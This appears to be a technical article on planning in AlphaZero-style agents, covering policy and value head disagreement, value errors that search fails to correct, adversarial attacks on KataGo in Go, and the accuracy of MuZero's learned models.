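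As a control, Grupen and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero from random starting positions, so that it saw every tic-tac-toe position many times. It made almost no confident value errors, but its KL score was worse than ordinary AlphaZero's. They conclude that accurate values don't guarantee agreement between the heads. But the result points to the same flaw in the score, because accurate values combined with a confident search would produce a high score even if the heads agreed perfectly.

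The score also uses the visit distribution instead of the raw prior. Near the end of a game, many of the 25 or 50 simulations reach the end of the game, so the search may choose a winning move that neither head favours. The score would then be high even though the heads agree. Since the formula makes no exception for moves that end the game, part of the score may also come from the value head's estimates of finished positions, where AlphaZero's search would use the real result.

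A lower KL score after VIS could therefore mean that the heads agree more or that the search is spreading its visits more evenly. The fall in value error is better evidence that training improved something, because value error doesn't depend on $\pi_v$.

The study shows that an AlphaZero agent can play perfectly with a value head that is confidently wrong in positions the agent avoids. It does not determine how often the two heads prefer different moves, or whether the problem shrinks with larger networks and longer searches. With 25 simulations, one visit changes a move's training target by four percentage points. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained with 800 simulations, so its prior learned from much finer targets.

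### Play without search

Grupen and colleagues say that search masks these faults. Grupen tests this claim in his thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), by having AlphaZero replay its tic-tac-toe matches against a perfect opponent, this time sampling its moves directly from the policy prior. Its results became considerably worse. The prior trained with VISA-VIS did much better, though it still didn't play perfectly.

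Grupen concludes that the network never has to learn a good policy for the whole game because search makes up for a mediocre prior. However, some of the drop may come from his sampling moves from the prior. If a prior gives the right move a 95% probability every time, sampling four moves will produce at least one mistake in 19% of games. Always playing the move with the highest prior would have avoided those mistakes.

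The test also compares the prior with the search, so it can't show whether the value head would have chosen better moves. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, come closer to separating the two heads. They trained AlphaZero with between 32 and 512 simulations per move on Connect Four and on 7×7 Hex, and checked it against perfect solvers. For comparison, they trained a network with only a value output, using a method called approximate value iteration (AVI). AVI doesn't wait for the result of the game. Its target for a position is the best value found by looking one move ahead:

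$$y(s) = \max_a \left[\, R(s,a) - \gamma\, V(s_a) \,\right]$$

As in AlphaZero's backup step, the minus sign switches between the two players' viewpoints.

Training with more simulations made AlphaZero's value estimates more accurate, but even with 512 simulations they were less accurate than AVI's. When Boige and colleagues ran AlphaZero's search with its own policy prior and AVI's values, it made fewer errors against the perfect solver at every search budget in both games. AlphaZero's prior could therefore support better play than its value head allowed.

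The same swap strengthened MiniZero, an independent AlphaZero implementation, in Othello and 9×9 Go. When Boige and colleagues instead removed the policy and searched with values alone, AVI's advantage over AlphaZero remained large. They suggest that AlphaZero depends on its policy to make up for weaker values.

AVI also explores differently from AlphaZero, and its network doesn't have to learn a policy, so the experiment doesn't show that game results are bad targets in themselves. Part of AlphaZero's measured value error is by design, because its value head predicts the results of imperfect self-play while the solvers assume perfect play. This difference can't explain the result of the swap, which tested the moves rather than the value estimates.

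### Large chess networks

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) separately tested the policy and value heads of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's design. They had the policy head play its most probable move and the value head play the move leading to the position it rated best. They tested the heads on 10,000 puzzles and rated all the players in a tournament.

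| Player | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value only | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, policy only | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela, value only | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 99.6% | 2858 |

A player solves a puzzle only by finding every move of the solution, so if the value head solves a puzzle and the policy head fails, they must have chosen different moves somewhere along the solution. AlphaZero's value head solved 25.9% more of the puzzles than its policy head, so the heads disagreed in at least 25.9% of them.

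The two heads chose the same moves in every puzzle that both solved, and differed on at least one move in every puzzle that only one solved. AlphaZero's policy head failed 43.9% of the puzzles and its value head failed 18.0%, so the heads disagreed in between 25.9% and 61.9% of them. The same calculation for Leela gives between 7.3% and 15.5%. Leela's heads therefore agreed more often than AlphaZero's, perhaps because Leela's network is stronger, although the two programs also differ in design and training.

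We can't apply these rates to ordinary games, because puzzles are tactical positions with one correct move at each turn, and a puzzle that takes several moves to solve gives the heads several chances to differ. In a quiet position, the heads may often favour different moves that are almost equally good.

Choosing a move with the value head requires evaluating the position after every legal move, which takes about 30 network calls on average, while the policy head needs only one. The value head's better score therefore does not mean that it learned more about chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) also notes that Leela plays better from its value head than from its policy head. The internal look-ahead described in that paper takes place in the part of the network that both heads share.

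AlphaZero solved 95.6% of the puzzles with 400 simulations, so someone who saw only its final moves would notice little of the disagreement between the two heads. This supports the claim that search also hides the disagreement in large networks.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) looked more closely at how the policy head fails, using a newer Leela network whose heads learned from the same two kinds of target as AlphaZero's. The policy head alone solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles. When it failed, the winning move was its second choice 71% of the time. Most of these disagreements should be easy for a search to settle, because a second choice usually has a high enough prior to get an early visit.

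Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why a prior trained on searches plays less well without search. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search, and the training positions came from games played with search, so they differ from the positions the network reaches without it. They also cite work on a smaller Leela network, in which the middle layers often identified the winning move and the final layer replaced it with a safer one.

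The policy was trained further through self-play without search, with the value head as the critic. This pulls the policy towards the value head's preferences, although a penalty kept it close to the original prior. After about 2,000 training steps, puzzle accuracy rose to 94.9% and accuracy on mate-in-four problems rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly.

A version trained only on puzzles improved the most at tactics but lost about 260 Elo points. The share of puzzles a head solves is therefore a poor measure of how well it plays, and the disagreements found in puzzles may not be the ones that decide games.

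For Go, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that searching with 512 simulations per move makes KataGo about 1,762 Elo points stronger than it is without search. Like Grupen's thesis test, this compares play with and without search, so it can't show how often the heads differ. Leela's and KataGo's networks are public, so a researcher could easily count disagreements in either program directly. For each position in a sample from ordinary games, they would compare the prior's first choice with the value head's ratings of the positions after every legal move.

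## Whether more search corrects a wrong value estimate

More search corrects a wrong value estimate if it reaches the end of the game or positions that the value head evaluates correctly. It helps much less if the value head makes the same mistake in every position the search can reach. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) gives an example of each case from Leela Chess Zero.

In one chess position, White can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen. Leela's policy prior gave the sacrifice 16% and a knight move 61%, and its value head rated the sacrifice at only +0.59. The search turned to the sacrifice after examining 11 positions and found the checkmate after 15, which replaced the estimate with the real result.

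In another position, White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's prior for the correct first move was 16.5%, and its value head rated that move at +0.27, just below the +0.29 for the move with the highest prior. After searching more than a million positions, Leela had still not found the checkmate. Zhou and Riis blame the policy network for guiding the search badly, and note that the exhaustive search used by conventional chess engines would find the checkmate almost at once.

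The prior on the first move was nearly the same in both positions, so it can't explain the different results. The longer checkmate also depends on moves deeper in the tree. The search probably explored one of those too little, and the value head's estimates did little to direct more search to it.

### How selection favours overestimates

Search also introduces error because it favors moves with high estimates, and some estimates are high by mistake. If a position has 10 equally good moves and the value head's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the move with the highest estimate is overrated by about 0.15 on average. With 100 moves, it is overrated by about 0.25.

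AlphaZero reduces this effect by averaging many evaluations below each move. How much this helps depends on whether the evaluations have different errors. If the value head's errors have standard deviation σ, and any two errors below the same move have correlation ρ, then the error in the average of *n* evaluations has standard deviation

$$\sigma_Q = \sigma\,\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

The second term shrinks as the search continues, but ρ does not. The table shows how much the best-looking of the 10 moves is overrated when each move gets the same number of evaluations.

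| Evaluations per move | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.114 |
| 80 | 0.017 | 0.109 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.109 |

A search of 800 simulations removes almost all of the overestimate if errors are independent, but less than a third if they are partly shared. When errors are partly shared, a search more than a hundred times longer removes almost nothing more.

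In practice, search corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. A move that looks good at first gets more simulations, which can reveal that it was overrated, while one that looks bad may not get a second visit.

Selection without averaging can be worse. Suppose a language model writes several answers to a question, and a second model, known as a verifier, scores them and keeps the best. Let 30% of the answers be correct, 69% be wrong with low scores, and 1% be wrong in a way that the verifier scores above every correct answer. The chance of keeping a correct answer from *N* attempts is

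$$0.99^N - 0.69^N$$

In this hypothetical example, the chance of selecting a correct answer rises from 30% with one attempt to 88% with ten, then falls to 37% with a hundred. A hundred attempts usually include at least one wrong answer that the verifier scores above the correct ones. The same pattern occurs whenever a rare type of wrong answer gets the highest scores. If the verifier never made such mistakes, more attempts would keep helping.

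### KataGo's mistake about rings of stones

The best-studied shared error in a search-based agent is in KataGo, the open-source Go program trained in the style of AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary, an opponent trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary trained by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

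In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, so it doesn't beat KataGo through general skill at Go.

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the group is captured, when it is too late to save it. In some games, the estimate fluctuates widely before settling on a loss.

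The researchers tested the adversary against the same KataGo network with four amounts of search.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Increasing its search about 2,400 times, to ten million simulations, raised its share of wins from 2.7% to 28%. But it still lost most of its games, and that much search takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The fall in its loss rate from 82% to 72% could be chance, since it amounts to five games out of 50.

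The value estimates may explain why the extra search did so little. If the value head rates the ring as safe, it will make the same error in nearly every position where the ring is still on the board. The search has to follow the line as far as the capture to correct the estimate, and little directs it there while KataGo appears to be winning easily.

Measurements inside the network also suggest that the two heads share a fault, because both may receive a misleading description of the position. When two positions differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it, the network's activity diverged in a few channels of its 26th layer, with no similar pattern in earlier layers. Later training against the attack changed the same channels.

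Search weakened an earlier attack on KataGo because the decisive position was close. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search but 15% when KataGo used eight simulations, since the search had to look only two passes ahead to reach the final score. The adversary still won 88% against eight simulations when it predicted KataGo's searches exactly.

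The ring attack bears on whether KataGo pursues winning or its own value estimate. During the attack, KataGo chooses moves towards positions that it rates as almost certain wins, and then loses. Its moves follow its estimates, so the fault is a large value error rather than value-goal divergence. A test that checked only whether KataGo's behaviour matched its value head would miss the problem.

Other Go programs share KataGo's ring weakness. One of the researchers learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used it to beat several more Go programs. The paper also cites a different attack, by Timbers and colleagues, on a private copy of AlphaZero. That attack won 90% of games when the victim didn't search and 65% when it used 800 simulations.

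### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 simulations. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations and 17.5% of 40 games against it with 100,000.

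In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested newer versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this made KataGo judge groups too locally. A vision transformer can compare distant points directly.

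None of the defences held against newly trained attackers.

| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
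| Nine rounds against attackers | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds against attackers | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones, predicting a recapture that is forbidden by a rule against repeating earlier positions. The attack works less well as KataGo searches more, probably because the forbidden move comes soon after the gift. KataGo's search applies the rule, so it can detect the problem once it looks that far ahead.

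The effect of more search varies more for ring attacks. The new attacker against the nine-round defence almost stopped winning when KataGo went from 512 to 4,096 simulations, whereas the final-round attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536. The effect therefore depends on both the type of mistake and whether the attacker has found a version of it that KataGo still makes in the positions it searches.

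The transformer result rules out convolution as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since an agent that only meets copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring. They found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. In the nine-round defence, however, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

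The transformer program was weaker than KataGo and needed 32,768 simulations to reach the level of top human players, so its 78% loss rate is not directly comparable with KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the weakness.

### Nim, where one counter can reverse the result

In Nim, unlike Go, a short calculation gives the true value of any position. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making every count even with each move.

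In Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to remove seven counters from the heap of nine, leaving 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2. Removing eight from that heap loses. Since a single counter can reverse the result, a network that reads most of the board correctly but misreads the rest gets no useful estimate.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, using 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move respectively. The value head's accuracy at telling won positions from lost ones was about 90% with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and close to chance (50%) with seven. The policy prior's accuracy also fell, and with seven heaps it was hardly better than choosing moves at random.

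They then gave the trained agents far more search in selected positions. The table shows the share of simulations that went to winning moves.

| Simulations | Heaps 1, 3, 5, 5, 9 | Heaps 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10 | Seven-heap opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.56% | 4.68% | 4.7% |
| 1,024 | 0.09% | 0.29% | 4.0% |
| 65,536 | 0.0015% | 53.7% | 5.3% |
| 4,194,304 | 0.00021% | 99.1% | 2.2% |

In the five-heap position, the prior gave 97.4% to removing eight counters from the last heap. The value head correctly rated that move at −0.99, but the search still hadn't found the winning move after four million simulations. Zhou and Riis blame the overconfident prior, but the visit counts suggest that the value head was also wrong about the winning move. The prior didn't keep that move out of the search, since it received one of the first 64 visits (1.56%). It still had only about one visit after 65,536 simulations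 and about nine after four million.

The value head must have rated the winning move badly as well on that first visit. The moves with the highest priors were all rated between −0.74 and −0.99, so if it had rated the winning move correctly, the search would have returned to that move immediately. The move's low prior then prevented the further visits that might have corrected the estimate.

In the six-heap position, the value head overrated a losing move at +0.62, while the winning move had only about three visits in the first 1,024 simulations. The search later abandoned the losing move, and by 65,536 simulations most visits went to the winning one. As expected, the overrated move received enough simulations to reveal the error, unlike the underrated move in the five-heap position.

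The size of the game doesn't explain the difference. The five-heap position can lead to only 2,880 positions, compared with 10,560 for the six-heap one. A program that listed every position would solve either almost instantly. The tree search ran over a thousand times as many simulations as there are possible five-heap positions, but most of those simulations followed lines it had already examined.

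The seven-heap opening has three winning moves out of 49. The value head rated the position after every move close to zero, and the prior was almost uniform, so neither gave the search reliable guidance. After four million simulations, the three winning moves together had received 2.2% of the visits, less than the 6% they would have received if visits were divided equally among all moves.

Two control experiments support the explanation that the network struggles to learn the binary rule. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables in five-heap Nim, the policy's accuracy doubled to about 80%, while the value accuracy hardly changed. So with five heaps, the policy head was the weaker part. They also trained the original network on a variant in which each player owns certain heaps and the correct strategy is to remove one counter at a time. The network learned this strategy within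 ten rounds of training.

Their network read the heaps in sequence, and they acknowledge that a design that ignores heap order might do better, so the results don't prove that AlphaZero can't learn Nim. They do show that even a very long search can fail to make up for what the network hasn't learned.

### Chomp and mistakes in the training labels

Chomp is another game whose winning strategy is hard to see in the pattern of the board. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it, along with everything below and to the right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses. Kong and colleagues compared the play of AlphaZero, running 800 simulations per move, with that of a perfect solver.

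On 9×9 and 10×10 boards, AlphaZero made no mistakes in the sample games. It opened by removing everything except the top row and left column, then mirrored its opponent's moves. This strategy doesn't work on 9×10 or 10×11 boards. In positions that had a winning move, AlphaZero played one 60.9% of the time on the 9×10 board and 47.4% of the time on the 10×11 board. It missed the winning opening move in every one of the 60 games on either board.

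AlphaZero's play improved as the board shrank. In a sample 10×11 game, AlphaZero, playing both sides, missed the first three chances to move into a winning position, then took every later one. This fits the idea that search corrects errors once the end of the game is close enough. But Kong and colleagues didn't vary the number of simulations, so their results don't show how much more search the early positions would need.

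Both heads were hard to train on the rectangular boards. The policy loss levelled off early, and the value loss stayed noisy and higher than on the square boards. Kong and colleagues then added the solver's winning moves to the policy's training, as they did for Connect Four. AlphaZero played perfectly in all 60 games on the 10×11 board and in 34 of 60 on the 9×10 board.

The value loss on the 10×11 board also fell almost to zero, even though the value head still learned only from game results. Better moves made those results more accurate. But the agent that played perfectly from the opening on that board still made mistakes in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves.

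Ordinary self-play can teach the value head wrong values. In Connect Four, Kong and colleagues found 814 positions that were lost for the player to move. That player still won from 117 of them (14.4%) because the opponent made a mistake. AlphaZero labels those 117 positions +1, although their true value is −1. If both sides keep making the same mistake, the value head can learn the error as a general rule, and the next round of searches will use it.

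### Mazes that change after training

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, deliberately created shared value errors. They trained AlphaZero to travel from the top-left corner of an 8×8 maze to the bottom-right. Two horizontal walls crossed the maze, each with a gap at one end. After training, they moved the gaps. The search used the new layout, so only the policy prior and the value head were out of date.

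The hardest test moved both gaps to the opposite ends. Standard AlphaZero rarely reached the goal, and larger search budgets made little difference. Replacing the policy prior with uniform exploration helped in some of the easier layouts, where only one gap had moved, but the results remained far below the best possible because the outdated value head still misdirected the search.

The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.95. Walking into a wall left the agent in the same square and carried no penalty. If the value head rates a square beside a closed gap at 0.8, a simulation that bumps into the wall once returns 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The value falls below 0.4 only after 14 bumps in a row. The search can therefore use most of its simulations in front of the wall, repeatedly averaging the same wrong estimate.

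Tamassia and Böhmer changed the search in three ways and left the network's weights unchanged. They removed the exploration bonus, so the search followed the highest values and went deeper. They kept the useful part of the search tree after each move instead of starting again. They also blocked any line that returned to a square already visited. The modified agent solved every layout, even with a small search budget.

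Blocking loops in the search mattered most. Without loop blocking, the agent's score in the swapped mazes was close to zero at every budget tested. In one demonstration, a search of 512 positions without it stayed in the corner where the gap used to be and never explored beyond the wall. With loop blocking, a search of the same size reached the goal repeatedly, because it could no longer return to the overrated squares and had to try others.

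The maze is small and its squares are easy to compare, so detecting a repeated position is simple. In Go, KataGo can examine millions of different positions that all contain the same ring, so blocking exact repetitions would not force it to search positions without the ring.

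## What changes when the agent plans in a learned model

In Tamassia and Böhmer's altered mazes, the search always used the current layout, so a better search could compensate for an outdated value head. MuZero plans in a learned model, without access to the real environment. If someone moved a gap in a wall, MuZero's search might keep planning routes through the old gap until further training changed the model.

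Gwern's argument that unlimited search recovers the true result doesn't carry over to MuZero. With unlimited search, MuZero would find the plan with the highest predicted return, but nothing in the search compares that prediction with what would really happen.

### Where the errors enter

A MuZero simulation that goes *l* steps deep returns

$$G = \hat r_1 + \gamma \hat r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1}\hat r_l + \gamma^{l}\,\hat v_l$$

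In MuZero, which plans in a learned model, every term in the value that a simulation backs up comes from the network. In AlphaZero, only the last term, the value of the leaf position, is an estimate, and the search uses the actual result instead when the simulation reaches the end of the game.

Looking one step further replaces the value of a state with a predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The error of the new estimate is at most

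$$|\hat r - r| + \gamma\,|\hat v(\hat s') - V(s')|$$

where *ŝ′* is the predicted next state and *s′* the real one. Suppose the value head is equally inaccurate before and after the step. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, the extra step improves this bound only if the reward error is less than 0.3% of the value error. The bound describes the worst case, and errors of opposite sign can cancel, but it shows why deeper search isn't automatically better in a learned model.

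More search can also turn a right choice into a wrong one, as in the earlier two-move example, where the search gave the outsider the wrong value. In MuZero, an error in the learned model can cause this even if the value head is accurate.

Two features of MuZero limit the effect of the model's errors. It encodes the real board or screen again before each search, so errors build up within a search but not over a whole game. It also trains on real outcomes. If the agent takes an action that the model overrated, the lower reward it receives becomes a training target. Training corrects underrated actions less, because the agent seldom takes them.

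### How accurate the learned model is

Since MuZero's model doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen, researchers judge it by the returns it predicts. A model is value-equivalent for a policy if following that policy in the model gives the same return as following it in the real environment. Planning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the model is value-equivalent for every deterministic policy, but MuZero's training data come from the policies it has already played.

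He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how close MuZero comes to this ideal. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. (Their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout.) For a sequence of *h* actions, they compared the real and predicted rewards:

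$$\left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\,\right|$$

The value head doesn't appear in this formula, so the error belongs to the model alone.

The first test used the easiest case, the agent's own current policy. The error was close to zero for the first few steps, then grew steadily even within the number of steps the model was trained to predict, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. At 50 steps the errors were much larger. The error grew even though over- and underestimates for different action sequences could cancel out in this measure.

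The next experiment evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. The pattern held in all three tasks and seemed to get stronger with training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became more predictable and its data less varied.

These unlikely sequences include many that no sensible agent would choose, so He and colleagues also tested whether a model could accurately evaluate a better policy that the same agent learned later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. If a model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy, searching longer in that model won't find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

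### How the prior protects the search

He and colleagues then used the models for planning. At the leaves of the search tree, they replaced the value head with random rollouts, which choose random actions inside the model and add up the predicted rewards, so the value head's accuracy didn't affect the results. They searched with the agent's policy prior and then with a uniform prior, calling theilatter version free search. They also repeated both searches with the real environment in place of the model.

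Free search in the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than free search in the real environment. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When search in the learned model used the agent's own prior and had enough simulations, it beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with the gain from searching in the real environment. In Breakout, it never beat the prior alone.

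Random rollouts make this a harsh test of the learned model. They include many actions that the agent would avoid, which is where the model is least accurate, and in Lunar Lander they ran for up to 128 steps although training had covered only ten. Running the same rollouts in the real environment controls for the weakness of random play but not for the model's larger errors under these conditions. MuZero's normal search instead stops at the leaf and uses the value head's estimate.

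In the real environment, a longer search soon made up for the lack of a good prior. In the learned model, the gap between the two priors was larger in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and extra simulations did little to close it. The prior must therefore do more than save time when the agent plans in a learned model.

He et al. think that the policy prior keeps the search where the model is accurate. The prior learns to match how often the search visits each action. Those visits also determine which actions the agent takes, and the model is trained on the resulting data, so it has usually been trained on the actions with a high prior. To check this, they measured the model's error along the simulated lines in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. With the agent's prior, the search stayed closer to familiar actions and the errors were smaller than with a uniform prior. They report this check for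 only one task and one stage of training.

A narrow prior thus helps MuZero in a way it doesn't help AlphaZero, by steering the search away from moves whose consequences the learned model may predict badly. A very low prior can hide a winning move from the search, but if the model predicts that move's consequences badly, examining it may bring no useful information. This benefit fades as the search gets longer and the prior loses influence.

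The prior also protects against errors in the value head. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the prior. Scores collapsed with any amount of search, even when the search used the real simulator, which rules out errors in the learned model as the cause.

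Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, gives the clearest case. It has five actions, so five steps of breadth-first search amount to trying each action once and choosing the one with the highest value. This did much worse than following the prior. With chess networks, by contrast, choosing moves with the value head worked better than choosing them with the policy head. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that value errors are larger after actions the agent rarely takes. Their breadth-first search also passed the highest value it found up the tree instead of an average, so it was especially likely to pick overestimates.

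Hamrick and colleagues used a simulator instead of the learned model, and He and colleagues used rollouts instead of the value head. The search did badly without the prior in both cases, so unfamiliar actions seem to cause problems in the model and in the value head independently.

### What the internal states contain

The experiments so far measured rewards and scores, while Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's internal states in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They added a decoder, a network that turns an internal state back into a board or screen, and trained it together with MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The decoder had no large or consistent effect on playing strength.

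In the two board games, the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones for several steps and became blurry by about step 20. Even when the model predicted a whole game from its first position, the decoded boards followed the course of the real game. In the Atari games, the predictions stayed accurate for five steps, the length used in training, and became less accurate when the model ran longer.

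A blurry picture doesn't prove that the agent has lost the information. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when the internal state came directly from the real screen, yet the agent scored about 359 points. The decoder may be bad at drawing small moving objects.

Guei and colleagues also found states in the search tree that can't occur in a real game. In one Gomoku search, the model placed stones on occupied points and kept playing after Black had won. White then completed five in a row, but the value head still predicted a win for Black. These impossible continuations take up more of the tree near the end of the game and in longer searches. The value stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game, so within that range they do little harm to the averages.

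A further test of whether averaging removes the model's errors compared the value head's output on predicted states with its output on the corresponding real states, first one state at a time and then averaged over 15 or 30 consecutive states. In Go and Gomoku, the average search depth is about 15 steps with 400 simulations and about 30 with more than 10,000.

Averaging reduced the error substantially in Go, because the model's errors sometimes raised the value and sometimes lowered it, but made no difference in Pong, because the errors consistently went in the same direction. Guei and colleagues argue that search in a learned model still converges on the best action if the errors average out to zero. This condition failed in Pong, but the errors remained small enough for the agent to play perfectly.

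Comparing the value head's estimates for the real and predicted boards shows how far the model drifts, but not whether the estimates are accurate. If the value head overrates a position by the same amount on both boards, the measured error is zero. Averaging can therefore hide the model's mistakes in Go without correcting the value head's own mistakes.

### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how trained agents respond to more search. In Go, they gave MuZero and AlphaZero equal search time, up to ten seconds per move, which is about 100 times as long as in training. MuZero matched AlphaZero throughout, although AlphaZero searched with the real rules. In Atari, MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move. Its average score across the 57 games rose slightly as simulations increased to about 100, then levelled off and eventually fell a little.

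Guei and colleagues found the same division between board games and Atari games with much smaller networks. More simulations made MuZero stronger at Go and Gomoku. They made no difference in Pong because the agent already had the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

Both groups attribute the difference to the accuracy of the model, and the decoded states are consistent with this explanation. The same few rules determine how any move changes a Go board, while an Atari screen contains many small objects moving at once. But neither group varied the model's accuracy within a single game, and looking ahead may also help less in Atari games.

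The Go result doesn't show that MuZero's model is accurate everywhere. In games between strong programs, the prior leads the search to plausible moves, which the model has had plenty of training on. An opponent like the one that beat KataGo would look for positions where the network fails, and MuZero's learned model is one more component that could fail there. Guei and colleagues suggest using decoded states to find such positions, but they didn't build an attack.

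### Search as a source of training data

If long searches help so little in Atari, search must contribute to MuZero's success in some other way. Hamrick and colleagues separated three uses of search: producing the training targets for the prior, choosing the agent's actions during training, and choosing its actions in the final evaluation.

Variants of MuZero were trained on eight tasks, with ten runs for each. The tasks were the Atari games Ms Pacman and Hero, the small maze game Minipacman, Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and the simulated bodies Acrobot (a double pendulum), Cheetah and Humanoid. Scores were scaled so that an untrained agent gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

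A minimal variant, which looked only one step ahead to compute its targets and otherwise acted from the prior, reached a median of 46.7. The table shows the results of adding deeper search to training. None of these agents searched during evaluation.

| Task | Search for targets | Search for actions | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
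| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

When the agent used search for both purposes in training but not in evaluation, the median reached 90.3. Most of MuZero's advantage over the minimal variant therefore came from using search during training.

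When Hamrick and colleagues limited the training search to a depth of two steps, the prior still became reasonably strong, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved the results in Ms Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go, but made them worse in Minipacman.

### Why the gains from search at evaluation differ

Hamrick and colleagues varied the amount of search in agents that were already trained. Across seven tasks (all but Go), full MuZero, which used 10 to 50 simulations, scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the same agents without search. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than full MuZero's. By contrast, the agents that He and colleagues trained did substantially better with full search than with the prior alone, and MuZero in Go kept improving with much longer searches.

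Looking at individual tasks resolves part of the conflict. In Hamrick and colleagues' Go experiment, MuZero beat Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, in 72% of games with search and 40% without. In Acrobot, search at evaluation roughly tripled the score. Neither gain shows up in the median because the other six tasks improved little.

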